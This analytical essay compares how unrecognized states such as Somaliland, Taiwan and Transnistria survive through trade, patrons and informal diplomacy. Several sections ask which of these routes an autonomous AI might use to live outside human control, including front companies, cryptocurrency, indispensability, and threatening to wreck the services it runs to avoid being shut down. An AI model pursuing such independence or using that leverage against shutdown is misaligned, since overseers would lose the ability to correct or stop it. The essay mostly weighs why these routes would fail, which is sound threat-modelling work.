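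By early December 2026, no other UN member had followed Israel in recognizing Somaliland. Donald Trump raised hopes in October by calling Somaliland "a totally different country" from Somalia, and hundreds of people celebrated in Hargeisa, according to Africanews' *Hundreds celebrate in Somaliland's capital after Trump comments* (2026). The United States did not change its policy. In mid-November, prices on the prediction market Kalshi implied a 2 percent chance of American recognition before 2027 and a 49 percent chance before Trump's term ends in January 2029, though trading was light.

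### How much location explains

Somaliland's location and its self-government both made it valuable to Israel. It had governed itself for three decades, but its coast became more valuable to Israel in late 2023, when the Houthi movement in Yemen began attacking Israel and ships in the Red Sea. Israel's Institute for National Security Studies notes that Somaliland lies 300 to 500 kilometres from Houthi positions, as Europa Press reports in *Trump declara que Somalilandia es un país y el Gobierno lo celebra* (2026). The institute also values Somaliland as a stable and reliable partner. Self-government made the location worth bargaining for, because a coast is of little use to a foreign navy if nobody there can keep an agreement.

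Somaliland's location has also not been enough to win recognition from governments with more obvious interests in Berbera. The United Arab Emirates has never recognized Somaliland, but a company from Dubai runs the port. A government that can get what it wants by contract has little reason to anger Somalia and the African Union by recognizing Somaliland. Israel was unusual because it already had poor relations with many of the states that would object.

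Recognition has brought new risks. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel promises Somaliland recognition will remain unchanged under new gov't* reports that a presidential adviser has asked Israel for air defences, citing Turkey's growing military presence in Somalia. If Israel agreed, Somaliland would begin to gain a patron state. Saudi Arabia, a major buyer of Somaliland's livestock, opposes the recognition. JNS's *Don't put Somaliland's Saudi livestock trade at risk* cites estimates that livestock made up about 75 percent of exports in 2024 and that earlier Saudi import restrictions over animal health cost $770 million in five years. So far there is no evidence that Saudi buyers have gone elsewhere.

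### Which of these conditions an AI could have

Local revenue is the part of Somaliland's model that an autonomous AI could most easily copy, by selling its work through a company and living on what customers paid. But Egal listened to the merchants because he couldn't easily borrow elsewhere or seize their wealth, not just because they provided income. An AI's customers would have similar influence only if they could take their business to a competitor and the AI couldn't use other people's computers for free.

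Consent would be harder for an AI to obtain. Many people might gladly use an AI's services, but the delegates at Borama went further and gave up their clans' weapons to a government whose form they had negotiated and whose president they had just replaced. The clans were roughly equal in strength, and many of the leaders already knew one another. Three of Somaliland's first four presidents had attended the same secondary school. People negotiating with an AI would have no such shared history, and they could not easily check whether it would keep its promises after someone modified it.

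Of the conditions that helped Somaliland survive, an AI is least likely to have a parent state too weak to act. In the 1990s Somalia had no army that could reach Hargeisa, and foreign powers were busy in the south, so Somaliland's clans had years to settle their disputes without much interference. An AI's data centres would probably be in a country with a working police force, and governments are unlikely to ignore a powerful AI for a decade. An AI would more plausibly survive because its host state, though able to shut it down, would lose too much by doing so.

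## Taiwan: unofficial relations and economic indispensability

Taiwan governs about 23 million people, and only twelve governments have formal diplomatic relations with it. Yet it buys American weapons, trades with nearly everyone and makes most of the world's advanced computer chips. Many people believe the chips protect Taiwan because so many countries would suffer if production stopped. Taiwan also has a legal arrangement with the United States that is older than its chip industry and provides much of what recognition would.

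### The UN seat and American recognition

The Republic of China was China's government until it lost a civil war to the Communists in 1949 and withdrew to Taiwan. It held China's UN seat for another 22 years, although the People's Republic of China (PRC) ruled the mainland.

In July 1971, Albania and 16 other countries asked the UN General Assembly to give China's seat to the PRC (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2021). The United States no longer wanted to keep the PRC out. According to The Diplomat (2021), it proposed that the PRC take the seat while Taiwan kept some form of representation.

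The American plan depended on a procedural motion to make Taipei's expulsion an "important question" requiring a two-thirds majority. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs records that the motion failed by 59 votes to 55 on 25 October, and that the Albanian resolution then passed by 76 to 35, just over two-thirds of the votes cast for or against. Taipei might therefore have lost under the stricter rule too, though some governments may have switched sides after the first vote.

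The resolution, which USC's China institute reproduces, recognized the PRC's representatives as the only legitimate ones for China and expelled those of Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's ruler. A Taiwanese diplomat told CNN (2021) that it decided only who represents China and didn't endorse the PRC's claim to the island. Her reading fits the operative clause, which doesn't mention Taiwan, but this hasn't helped Taiwan rejoin the UN, because the PRC can now veto any new member.

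On 1 January 1979 the United States switched recognition as well. It accepted the PRC as China's sole legal government and "acknowledged" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. It also gave notice that it would end its defence treaty with Taiwan.

### The Taiwan Relations Act

US courts normally refuse to hear a suit by a government that the United States does not recognize. Many American laws on trade, loans and visas also apply only to foreign "countries" or "governments". Without new legislation, Taiwan could have lost access to all of this. Congress passed the *Taiwan Relations Act* (1979) that April to prevent it, mainly through these rules:

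- Where a US law refers to foreign countries, nations, states or governments, it also covers Taiwan.
- Where a US law requires recognition or diplomatic relations, Taiwan is exempt from the requirement.
- Taiwan can sue and be sued in US courts.
- Recognition of the PRC does not affect property that Taiwan's authorities own, so the PRC cannot claim it as China's new government.
- Where a case depends on the law in Taiwan, courts use the law that people there actually apply.
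- Treaties in force at the end of 1978 continue until someone lawfully ends them.

If an American supplier breaks a contract with a ministry in Taipei, the ministry can sue, and the judge can hear the case without deciding whether Taiwan is a state.

The Act makes weaker commitments about war. It says the United States will supply enough defensive arms for Taiwan to defend itself, and it calls any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force, boycott or embargo a matter of "grave concern". But if Taiwan is threatened, the president only has to inform Congress, and together they decide on "appropriate action", which leaves them free to do very little.

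### An embassy in all but name

Under the Act, the US government conducts official business with Taiwan through the American Institute in Taiwan, a nonprofit corporation registered in Washington. The State Department pays much of the institute's costs under a contract, and the institute's *Taipei Main Office* page lists a staff of more than 550. Employees can notarize documents, protect the estates of Americans who die in Taiwan and do other consular work with full legal effect. The institute also signs agreements for US agencies, and these need the same congressional approval as agreements the agencies sign themselves.

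For more than two decades, American officials had to leave government service before they could work at the American Institute in Taiwan. The Taiwan Relations Act let them keep their pension rights and gave them a right to return to their old agencies. A 2002 law allowed agencies to assign staff to the institute directly, according to the State Department OIG's *Inspection of the American Institute in Taiwan-Taipei and Kaohsiung* (2023).

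The inspectors judged the institute largely by the standards they use for embassies. Its director met Taiwan's president, vice-president and foreign minister within a three-month period in 2023, and its staff included officials from the departments of Defense, Commerce and Justice. But its representatives do not count as diplomats, and its written agreements are not treaties. Taiwan runs a matching office in Washington.

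The Taiwan Relations Act binds only the United States. The Act includes a provision that nothing in it supports excluding Taiwan from international financial institutions, but the PRC took over China's places at the IMF and the World Bank a year after it passed. Taiwan's unofficial offices elsewhere depend on each host government's goodwill. In July 2026 Papua New Guinea ordered Taiwan's office there to close. Taiwan could retaliate economically, but it still lost the office. It later withdrew its staff and stopped buying liquefied natural gas from the country on the spot market, as UA.News' *Taiwan to close office in Papua New Guinea and halt LNG purchases* (2026) reports.

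### The twelve governments that recognize Taipei

Twelve governments still had formal ties with Taiwan on 6 November 2026, Blanchard reports in *Ties with Paraguay unaffected, Taiwan says after president resigns*. EFE's *Taiwán siempre mantendrá una «actitud abierta» para restablecer relaciones con Honduras* lists the seven in Latin America and the Caribbean as Paraguay, Guatemala, Belize, Haiti, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Saint Lucia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The other five are Eswatini, Palau, the Marshall Islands, Tuvalu and the Holy See.

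Fewer states now recognise Taiwan, although its government works as well as ever. Visoka (2025), in *The Diplomacy of State Derecognition*, finds that governments usually withdraw recognition to gain money, trade or better relations with a larger power, and seldom because a state has stopped meeting the legal criteria. Honduras switched recognition to the PRC in 2023, hoping for economic gains. Its shrimp sales to Taiwan then fell from more than $100 million in 2022 to $16 million in 2025, and Chinese buyers did not make up the difference, according to AP's *Honduras weighs shift in China-Taiwan ties as Trump pushes for US dominance* (2026). During his campaign, Honduras's new president favoured switching back, but in June 2026 his government denied holding talks with Taipei.

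Taiwan's twelve formal allies can speak for it in forums that exclude it. In September 2026 the leaders of Paraguay, Eswatini and Palau called for its inclusion at the UN General Assembly, according to Focus Taiwan's *Paraguay, Eswatini, Palau advocate for Taiwan's inclusion in UN* (2026). None of the twelve could defend Taiwan in a war. It depends on the United States, which does not recognize it, for arms and possible military intervention.

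### The argument that chips protect Taiwan

The journalist Craig Addison called Taiwan's electronics industry a "silicon shield" in a 2001 book of that name. The argument is much stronger now because one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes the processors that Apple, Nvidia and many others design.

Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking depends on which chips count as advanced. For the newer generations of logic chips, labelled below 10 nanometres, Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association put Taiwan's share of capacity at 92 percent in 2019 and 69 percent in 2022, with South Korea holding the rest. Common estimates for the newest chips are still around 90 percent.

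The same two organizations estimated in 2021 that a one-year halt in Taiwan's logic-chip production would cost electronics makers about $490 billion in revenue. Replacing the capacity permanently would take at least three years and $350 billion. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated the wider damage in the first year of a war or a blockade:

| | Loss of output in a war | Loss of output in a blockade |
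|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12% |
| China | 17% | 9% |
| United States | 7% | 3% |
| World | 10% | 5% |

These losses could protect Taiwan in two ways. China might decide not to attack because its factories need the chips, and the United States and its allies might intervene because their factories do too. But the table overstates the chips' contribution, because China would also lose much of its trade through sanctions and closed shipping routes, and most of that loss would occur even if Taiwan made no chips.

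China's dependence on Taiwan's chips has also weakened, because since 2022 the United States has restricted which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. China now receives less from Taiwan's best factories, so it would lose less if they stopped production, while American companies would still lose a great deal. In a long rivalry over AI, this difference could even give China a reason to attack.

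### Seizing, moving or destroying the factories

China would have trouble using TSMC's plants after a war because they need Dutch lithography machines, American software, imported chemicals and thousands of engineers who know how to run them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories inoperable. The industry's value may still attract an invader, and the main danger is that China's leaders might wrongly believe they could capture it in working order.

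In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan make itself not worth conquering, because they thought the United States might no longer be able to deter China by threatening to defeat an invasion. Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, and the United States would help evacuate the engineers. An invasion would then leave China with a hostile island and without the chips its economy needs.

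The threat to destroy the factories is hard to make credible, because once an invasion had begun, carrying it out would no longer prevent the invasion and would ruin whatever future Taiwan had left. McKinney and Harris therefore suggested a mechanism that an invasion would trigger automatically. Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea, and in 2023 the defence minister said the armed forces would not tolerate anyone bombing the plants. The plan could also weaken the argument that allies would defend Taiwan to save the factories, since they would have less reason to fight once the factories were destroyed. And it would do little to deter Chinese leaders who want Taiwan for reasons of national pride.

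Customers are meanwhile reducing their dependence on Taiwan. TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025. It expects the completed site to hold about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and later chips. Under a trade agreement in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government offered another $250 billion in credit guarantees. The US commerce secretary said he wanted 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to move there, which Taiwan's vice-premier called impossible.

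In *Great Power Competition, Clientelism, and De Facto States*, Marandici (2024) expects patrons to focus on a client's military and foreign policy and interfere less in its economy. Chips, Taiwan's most valuable industry, are an exception because the United States now treats them as a security matter. This gives Taiwan's protector a reason to want the chip factories on American soil.

Moving chip production out of Taiwan will take years. The first Arizona plant began making 4-nanometre chips in late 2024, when TSMC was about to introduce chips two generations newer in Taiwan. In 2024, the two organizations that measured Taiwan's share forecast that it would fall to 47 percent by 2032, when the United States would have 28 percent. Taiwan would still be very hard to replace, but an American president might find its loss easier to accept.

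### What else has kept Taiwan independent

Chips cannot explain how Taiwan survived its first four decades apart from mainland China. Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987, and it took the lead in the most advanced chips only in the late 2010s. Taiwan had survived two crises in the 1950s, when Chinese forces shelled islands it held near the mainland.

Geography and American power explain that period better. An invader has to cross about 130 kilometres of sea and then land on an island with few suitable beaches. The United States sent its navy into the strait in 1950, when the Korean War began, and defended Taiwan under a treaty from 1955 until the end of 1979. It wanted to contain communism in Asia and later to keep China from dominating the western Pacific. The arms provisions of the *Taiwan Relations Act* also date from a time when Taiwan's chip industry hardly mattered.

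Taiwan's economic weight helps explain how it manages without recognition. Dozens of governments keep unofficial offices there because their companies do business with it. Its wealth also pays for weapons that Somaliland could never afford. It is harder to judge whether its chip industry has prevented a war, because Taiwan has had other protections all along.

### Whether people could afford to stop an AI

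Stopping an AI could become damaging even if the AI never sought power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI takes over that work, people could gradually lose their influence, even if every system does what its users ask.

Competition would speed this up. A company that kept close human oversight would lose business to one that let AI make decisions faster. Once enough people used AI to deal with each other, anyone who refused would be at a disadvantage, much as people without lawyers are in court now. Firms would also stop training people for jobs they expected to automate. This step most resembles the chip industry, because a society that later wanted to go back to human workers would have few people left who could do the work.

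Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' argument includes only the feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that societies also notice what is happening to them, and that people organize, protest and change the rules. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies that profit from AI to use their money to influence the governments and public opinion that might restrain them. The chip industry partly supports both views. Governments noticed their dependence on Taiwan and spent heavily to reduce it, but they began late and remain dependent.

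Kulveit and colleagues' argument, even if correct, is about AI as a whole, and a society that could not give up AI might still be able to switch off any particular system. TSMC's customers cannot replace it quickly because a competitor needs years to build factories and learn to run them. A ministry that distrusted its AI, by contrast, could buy a rival company's model or run another copy of the same model under stricter control. For many tasks the change might take weeks. The stronger the competition that drives people to adopt AI, the more replacements they are likely to have.

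The change would take longer in an office that one system had run for years, because a new model would have to learn its records and exceptions. Officials could shorten the delay by requiring written procedures in advance. But a rival model would be a poor substitute if it shared the fault that made people want to stop the first one.

An AI might try to keep its position by threatening to wreck the services it ran, as McKinney and Harris proposed that Taiwan do with its factories. The threat would give the AI's host an urgent reason to build backups, and the AI would have no army or sea to protect it in the meantime.

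## Informal trade, money and sanctions evasion

Taiwan trades easily because other governments changed their laws or opened unofficial offices to make it possible. Most unrecognized authorities get much less help, so their traders often depend on somebody else's papers and bank accounts.

### What a shipment needs

Suppose a farmer in an unrecognized territory sells a container of oranges abroad. The buyer's customs office wants a certificate of origin to decide which tariff applies, and plant-health inspectors want proof that the fruit carries no pests. Both expect these papers from an authority their government accepts. The buyer's bank needs a code that identifies the farmer's bank. The ship needs insurance, which an insurer may refuse if the parent state has declared the port closed. If the oranges arrive rotten, a court may have to decide whether to recognize the territory's laws.

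The parent state may also use force. In August 2009 Georgia's coastguard seized the *Buket*, a tanker taking fuel to Abkhazia, and a Georgian court sentenced its Turkish captain to 24 years in prison. Georgia freed him within weeks, after Turkey intervened, but other crews now knew they risked seizure and prison.

### Transnistria's Moldovan papers

Transnistrian exporters avoid most of these problems by using a Moldovan legal identity. A firm registers with an agency in Chișinău, Moldova's capital, clears its goods through Moldovan customs and receives a Moldovan certificate of origin. Customs officers in Romania then treat the goods as a Moldovan export.

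The European Union (EU) extended its free-trade area with Moldova to the country's whole territory in December 2015. According to HotNews' *Un teritoriu „al oligarhilor pragmatici* (2026), Transnistrian firms got access on condition that they used Moldovan customs. Ukraine closed its border with the region after Russia's 2022 invasion, so all the region's exports now cross land that Moldova controls. Cebotari, a journalist at Radio Moldova, reports that 2,478 firms from the region were registered in Moldova at the start of 2026, most of them temporarily. In 2025 Moldova issued them 3,894 certificates of origin, 2,099 of which qualified goods for preferential treatment in trade with the EU, according to the Government of Moldova's *Economic agents from the Transnistrian region continue to export predominantly*.

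Moldova Live's *Transnistria* gives the EU's share of the region's exports up to 2025, and Ziarul de Gardă's *UE* (2026) adds the latest figure.

| Period | Share of exports going to the EU |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 49% |
| 2020–2021 | 58–60% |
| 2022 | 65% |
| 2023 | 83% |
| 2024 | about 75% |
| 2025 | 71% |
| First half of 2026 | 76.9% |

The date of the peak is uncertain, because the Government of Moldova's *Exports from the Transnistrian region of the Republic of Moldova* puts the 83 percent share in 2024. The share can also be high even when total trade has collapsed. Exports fell by 54 percent to $130 million in the first five months of 2025, after Russian gas stopped, according to Moldova Live's *Sharp Decline in Transnistrian Foreign Trade Amid Energy Disruptions* (2025).

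Transnistrian firms use Moldovan papers to trade, which gives Moldova power over them. OSW's *Moldova* (2026) reports that Moldova began charging these firms customs duties on imports in January 2024, and that it also required them to hold environmental permits or risk losing the right to import. The duties bring in about 166 million lei a year, or roughly €8.5 million, according to Radio Moldova's *Transnistrian business integration into Moldova's legal framework grows*. Newspapers in Tiraspol, Transnistria's capital, called the charges "economic genocide".

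On 1 September 2026 Moldova added value-added tax (VAT) and excise on some imports. A company in the Moldovan tax system can reclaim the VAT it pays on supplies. Kommersant explains that a Transnistrian company not fully in the system cannot, so the tax becomes an extra cost. Four weeks later Transnistria's foreign minister, Vitaly Ignatiev, said that its enterprises had practically stopped working. The new tax alone is unlikely to have had that effect, because the first stage covers goods such as alcohol, tobacco, perfume, furs and cars, and industrial output had already fallen sharply in 2025. Base metals and fuels follow in January 2027, which could do more damage to factories.

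Some of the firms could not easily pay the tax even if they wanted to. Interfax reports that Moldova's prime minister asked banks and the anti-money-laundering service to make it easier for the firms to open bank accounts. Moldova expects about $200 million in extra revenue once the full regime applies in 2030, and has promised to spend it on the region.

### Northern Cyprus after the *Anastasiou* ruling

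Turkish Cypriot exporters once exported to the European market with certificates their own officials issued. British customs refused certificates that named the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus, but accepted ones stamped "Cyprus Customs Authorities", although the recognized government of Cyprus had not issued them. Greek Cypriot citrus growers, including a company called Anastasiou, challenged this in a British court, which referred the matter to the European Court of Justice.

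In *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1994), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Communities, Britain and the European Commission argued that the trade agreement with Cyprus was meant to benefit all Cypriots, that accepting papers from the north did not amount to recognition, and that northern inspectors were as dependable as southern ones.

The court ruled against them on 5 July 1994. It reasoned that a certificate depends on cooperation between officials in both countries. An importing state that suspects a forgery or finds a contaminated load has to ask the issuing authority to investigate, and the court held that European officials could not ask this of an authority their governments did not recognize. On this reasoning, better inspections in the north would have made no difference. The court's claim that cooperation was impossible is doubtful, since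 some member states had accepted the certificates for years. Its argument for a uniform rule was stronger, because other member states had refused them.

Britain changed its practice within weeks. A minister told Parliament that most farm goods would be affected because they needed plant-health certificates, and that all northern goods would lose their preferential access (Hansard, 1994). The ruling took away the papers that made much of the trade with the north possible or profitable, but it did not ban that trade.

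Exporters then tried sending citrus through Turkey, where inspectors could certify it. The court accepted this route in principle in 2000, but in 2003 it ruled that citrus growers could meet one plant-health requirement only in the country of origin.

Since 2004, an EU regulation has let goods from northern Cyprus enter the EU market across the Green Line, the ceasefire line that divides the island. The Turkish Cypriot Chamber of Commerce, a business association, issues the papers, so nobody has to accept a document from the unrecognized government. Little trade uses this route. The European Commission's *Twenty-second report on the implementation of Council Regulation (EC) No 866/2004* (2026) puts it at €14.4 million in 2025, down 5.3 percent. The record, in 2023, was only €16 million, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission assures of ongoing support for reunification of Cyprus*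 (2024). By comparison, Transnistria sold the EU roughly $100 million of goods in the first five months of 2025, during its worst slump in decades.

The Commission's report describes several reasons for the low figure:

- Banks on the two sides cannot transfer money to each other, and Turkish Cypriot businesses cannot open accounts in the south.
- Heavy lorries need documents from the Republic of Cyprus before they can cross.
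- Some southern shops are reluctant to stock northern products.
- Northern prices have risen. The Commission authorized trade in honey, for instance, but nobody sold any because it cost too much.

The northern authorities hinder trade too, by demanding import permits and charging VAT on goods already taxed in the south.

Transnistria has an advantage because Moldova, its parent state, is willing to certify its goods and wants it to trade. Nearly all Transnistria's residents are also Moldovan citizens. Its experience suggests that an unrecognized territory can trade extensively using its parent state's documents, provided the parent state sees this as a step toward reunification.

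### Hawala and remittance firms

In places that banks will not serve, people often send money through hawala, a system of brokers who pay out on each other's behalf and settle later. Hawala is older than modern banking, and many countries license it.

Suppose a woman in Minneapolis wants to send $200 to her mother in Burao, in Somaliland. She gives a local broker $208, and he messages a partner in Burao, who pays the mother $200 from his own cash. The Minneapolis broker now owes his partner $200. After 25 such transfers, he owes $5,000 and has collected $200 in fees. A shopkeeper in Burao then needs to pay an American supplier $5,000. He gives the money to the Burao partner, and the Minneapolis broker pays the supplier. This settles the debt between the brokers, who can share the fees.

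The partner in Burao pays out before he receives anything, and he may have no practical way to sue. He relies on the other man's wish to keep doing business and on relatives or clan elders who would hear about a default. The system is therefore cheap for people who know one another but hard for a stranger to enter.

Brokers who trust one another still need banks. The large Somali remittance firms collect money from thousands of customers in rich countries and hold bank accounts there. In November 2001 the United States froze the assets of al-Barakaat, then Somalia's largest remittance company, on suspicion of links to terrorism. Staff of the 9/11 Commission later reported that the FBI could not substantiate any such links. In 2013 the British bank Barclays decided to close the accounts of about 250 money-transfer firms. One of them, Dahabshiil, which began in Burao, had to go to court to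 keep its account open temporarily. Both decisions threatened families in Somaliland who had no say in them, although neither was aimed at Somaliland itself.

### Intermediaries in other states

Money can also move through a chain of partial recognition. Russia did not recognize the separatist republics in Donetsk and Luhansk, in eastern Ukraine, until 2022, but it had already recognized South Ossetia, which recognized both republics. A bank in South Ossetia handled payments between Russia and the two territories, and Vneshtorgservis, a company registered in South Ossetia, ran factories that the separatists had seized. The arrangement let Russian businesses keep some formal distance, but the United States still put Vneshtorgservis under sanctions in 2018.

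Intermediaries expect payment for their risk, and buyers expect a discount. The Kurdish regional government in northern Iraq is a lawful autonomous authority, but it faced much the same problem as a de facto state when it exported oil without Baghdad's consent. Iraq threatened buyers with lawsuits, so it had to sell below the market price. In 2014 a tanker carrying about a million barrels waited off Texas for months while Iraq fought the sale in an American court, and the oil never came ashore there.

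Most Kurdish oil exports went through a pipeline across Turkey. In March 2023 arbitrators ordered Turkey to pay Iraq about $1.5 billion for allowing some of these exports. Turkey stopped the flow and did not resume it until September 2025. The Kurdish government, which had built its budget on this route, lost it because of a case between Iraq and Turkey.

Transnistria's gas payments are similarly exposed. The region's economy minister linked the shortage of late 2025 to a decline in settlement transactions within the EU, according to European Interest's *Under economic emergency, Transnistria relies on trade with EU member countries* (2026).

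### North Korea's digital thefts

Recognition doesn't guarantee access to money. North Korea is a UN member and has diplomatic relations with most countries, but sanctions over its nuclear weapons shut it out of much of the world's banking. The country has turned to stealing cryptocurrency, which it can transfer without a bank.

Hackers linked to North Korea stole at least $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, 51 percent more than in 2024, according to figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis reported in Payment Expert's *North Korea-linked hackers stole $2bn in crypto in 2025* (2025). That was about 59 percent of all cryptocurrency stolen that year (Garcia, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*, 2025). A single attack on the exchange Bybit accounted for $1.5 billion.

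The 2026 theft from the exchange Binance was more than four times as large, at $6.36 billion. The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026) puts this at 22 percent of North Korea's 2025 output. Most of the money left Binance within 20 minutes, according to iProUP's *Hackeo a Binance y otros ataques explican el récord de robos cripto* (2026). The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and Kim Jong Un's sister called the accusation absurd.

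Estimates of how much cryptocurrency North Korea has stolen differ. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026) attributes $7.4 billion to 2026, which leaves $5.4 billion for 2017 to 2025. Chainalysis had estimated the total through 2025 at $6.75 billion. Both firms infer the thief from technical evidence, and they evidently disagree about some thefts before 2026.

Tracing stolen cryptocurrency is easier than recovering it. Most cryptocurrencies record transfers on a public ledger, so investigators can often follow the money, but they need an exchange or the currency's issuer to block it. Two months after the Bybit theft, Bybit's chief executive said that about 69 percent of the funds were still traceable, 28 percent could no longer be traced and less than 4 percent had been frozen. Freezes after the Binance theft covered a much larger share, about $3 billion or nearly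 half. A Bloomberg analyst told The Korea Times that North Korea could still keep billions even if half the money were recovered. Binance covered most of the loss itself rather than leaving it to its customers.

North Korea also has to convert stolen tokens into something it can use. In 2020 US prosecutors charged two Chinese traders with laundering more than $100 million for North Korean hackers. The people who helped the hackers spend the money were easier to identify and punish than the hackers, who were out of reach in a nuclear-armed state.

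### Cryptocurrency mining in Abkhazia and Transnistria

Cryptocurrency mining, which earns new coins by running computers that use a lot of electricity, is the nearest precedent for large-scale computing in unrecognized territories. Foreign police cannot simply enter a building there, and courts have little reach.

Abkhazia attracted cryptocurrency miners with electricity that cost less than one US cent per kilowatt-hour. Most of its power comes from the Enguri hydroelectric plant. The dam is on land Georgia controls and the turbines are on the Abkhaz side, so neither can run the plant alone. Mining added to demand that the old grid could barely meet. Abkhazia's government cut miners off in late 2018, briefly allowed registered ones in 2020, and banned mining again that December during rolling blackouts. Police have since raided hidden sites and confiscated machines.

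The bans did not solve the shortage, and in December 2024 households had electricity for only a few hours a day. Low water at Enguri and widespread electric heating also contributed, and nobody has a reliable figure for how much electricity illegal miners were using.

Transnistria's parliament legalized cryptocurrency mining in 2018 and offered investors special economic zones. The offer depended on unpaid Russian gas and lost that basis in 2025. Moldova will also tax the mining equipment. Antena 3's *Se închide „paradisul fiscal” din Transnistria* (2026) reports that the new tax regime will cover computers, data-processing machines and electricity from April 2027. OSW lists computers among the goods taxed since September 2026, but the government timetable that Interfax reports supports the later date.

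In both places, miners were sheltered from foreign authorities but still depended on the local power supply. Abkhazia's rulers turned against them when residents lost electricity, without any foreign government demanding it.

### Who could betray an AI

An autonomous AI would face the same customs offices, banks and courts, but with no citizens or territory to bargain with. It could use a company's legal identity, as Transnistrian firms use Moldova's. But the company's directors could resign, talk to the police or keep the money. The AI could not sue them without revealing itself, and a court would probably not hear its claim anyway.

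Hawala brokers would be no easier to rely on. They extend credit to people they expect to meet again and whose relatives they know. An AI might build a reputation by paying promptly for years, but a broker would have little to fear from cheating it, because it would have no clan to shame him.

Cryptocurrency is a partial exception, because nobody needs a legal identity to hold it. Spending it is harder, because people who knowingly accepted stolen money for hardware, electricity or work could go to prison. North Korea can protect its hackers at home while others take these risks, but an AI without a patron state would have no such protection.

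A government might still let an AI trade through a registered company, as Moldova does with Transnistrian firms. Registration would give the government a list of the people acting for the AI and a licence it could withdraw. Moldova waited years before using its leverage to collect taxes, and by then most of Transnistria's exports depended on Moldovan papers.

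## Diplomacy without recognition

Moldova can deal with Transnistrian exporters by issuing forms, but a ceasefire or a prisoner exchange requires officials to talk to the other side. Governments use the term "engagement without recognition" for dealings arranged to avoid accepting the other side as a state. Ker-Lindsay and Berg (2018) warn in *A conceptual framework for engagement with de facto states* that isolating a de facto state can push it closer to its patron and make it less willing to join peace talks that it already considers lopsided.

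### Why intention decides

In 1963 the United States and East Germany both signed a nuclear test ban treaty. President Kennedy told reporters that this did not mean the United States recognized East Germany, because recognition was "a matter of intent". Ker-Lindsay (2015), in *Engagement without recognition*, builds his analysis on this principle. He concludes that a government cannot recognize a state by accident, and that it can deal with an unrecognized state in almost any way as long as it keeps denying recognition and does not open an embassy or appoint an ambassador.

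| Usually read as recognition | Usually not, if the government denies it |
|---|---|
| A statement or letter announcing recognition | Talks with the entity's leaders, especially about peace |
| A letter to the "President of the Republic of Kosovo" | A meeting with the "leader of the Turkish Cypriot community" |
| An embassy or an ambassador, even a non-resident one | A liaison, trade or information office |
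| A treaty between the two as states | A treaty with many parties, including the entity |
| An official delegation at an independence ceremony | A diplomat who attends such an event to observe |
| A joint declaration of recognition by several governments | A regional meeting where the entity sits under a neutral name |

Greece has gone further than the right-hand column suggests. In March 2013 its foreign minister received Kosovo's foreign minister at the ministry in Athens, used his full title and agreed that Kosovo could open a commercial office. Greece still insisted that it did not recognize Kosovo. Ker-Lindsay thinks this may be as far as a government can go without recognizing a state. A government's formal position is a poor guide to how much it will deal with an unrecognized state, so *The Politics of Recognition and Engagement*, a volume edited by Armakolas and Ker-Lindsay, sorts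 EU members into strong and weak recognizers and soft and hard non-recognizers of Kosovo.

In 2008 New Zealand's prime minister said that the country would neither recognize Kosovo nor refuse to, and that its later dealings would imply whether it recognized Kosovo. New Zealand gave up this approach in November 2009 and sent Kosovo a letter of recognition.

A government recognizes a state only if it intends to, but contact without that intention can still be unlawful. Britain did not intend to recognize Northern Cyprus when it accepted its export certificates, but the European Court of Justice still ruled against the practice. Saying that contact does not imply recognition also does not satisfy the parent state. When US Vice President Joe Biden crossed into northern Nicosia in 2014, he said that his visit changed nothing about recognition, but many Greek Cypriots were still furious.

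### Titles and meeting places

Diplomats use small signals to make their denials believable. They avoid official titles or put them in quotation marks. They also avoid presidential palaces, so members of a British parliamentary committee met the Turkish Cypriot prime minister at his party's headquarters in 2009. When Britain's foreign secretary, Jack Straw, went to the presidential palace in 2006, the Foreign Office called it the "office of the Turkish Cypriot leader", but the president of Cyprus refused to see Straw. When the leaders of China and Taiwan first met, in 2015, they called each other "Mister".

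It can be easier for a foreign official to meet the president of a de facto state than a junior minister. The visitor can treat the president as the leader of a community in a peace process, whereas meeting the agriculture minister implies that his ministry is in charge of farming. Foreign ministers are the hardest to meet because their job is to represent a state, but even the taboo on meeting them has weakened. Ker-Lindsay describes how Özdil Nami, a Turkish Cypriot foreign minister known for supporting reunification, met State Department and White House officials in Washington in March 2014. A few months later he had lunch with seven EU ambassadors, and Cyprus publicly told diplomats to be more careful.

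Cyprus has been flexible about meeting Kosovo's leaders, although it does not recognize Kosovo. Its foreign minister had breakfast with Kosovo's prime minister and foreign minister in New York in 2013.

### Offices and registered agents

An office without diplomatic status can do much of an embassy's work. The United States and China ran liaison offices in each other's capitals for most of the 1970s before they exchanged ambassadors, and the American Institute in Taiwan now does a similar job in Taipei. The United States, Britain and Germany have more limited offices in north Nicosia, which belong to their embassies in the Republic of Cyprus. These offices help citizens of their home countries and Turkish Cypriots with consular matters and have no official dealings with the Turkish Cypriot authorities, though the ambassadors do meet Turkish Cypriot officials.

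Even the name of an office can affect diplomatic relations. Taiwan usually names its offices abroad after Taipei, which avoids implying that Taiwan is a country. When Lithuania let one open under the name "Taiwanese" in 2021, China downgraded diplomatic relations and Lithuanian exporters found their goods blocked at Chinese customs.

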